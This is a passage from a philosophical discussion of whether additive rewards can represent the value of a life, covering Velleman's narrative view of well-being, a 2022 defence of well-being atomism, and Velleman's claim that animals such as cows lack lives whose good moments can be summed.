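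This is a much stronger objection to adding up momentary well-being than to additive rewards. A utility over histories can depend on events as well as feelings, so it can rank the election above the lottery. The telescoping reward then expresses that utility as a sum of rewards. If the election makes the politician's life better by 3 because it redeems his struggle, the reward for winning it is 3 higher than the reward for winning the lottery, even if he feels no better. The rewards still add up to the value of the life, but they no longer measure how good each moment is.

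Some philosophers reject Velleman's conclusion. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends the view that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments. If that is right and the elected politician has the better life, at least one of his moments must be better for him than the corresponding moment in the lottery winner's life. Velleman would deny this, because he thinks how well someone is doing at a given time depends only on the facts of that time.

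He also thinks that people have two kinds of interest, one in doing well at each moment and one in having a good life, and that neither automatically overrides the other. Some turns in a life story may be so bad that no amount of momentary well-being makes up for them. If the well-being in a life is limited, a large enough penalty can still represent this, as with the robot's safety, unless the person refuses even the smallest risk of such a turn.

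Velleman's conclusion about animals is more radical. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as existing over time, so it can't care about one sequence of good moments more than another. He concludes that it makes no sense to add up the cow's good moments or combine them by any other rule. The dopamine evidence doesn't refute this, because a brain can combine predictions about later rewards without the animal caring about its life as a whole. If Velleman is right, a cow that learns to increase its return doesn't thereby get a better life.
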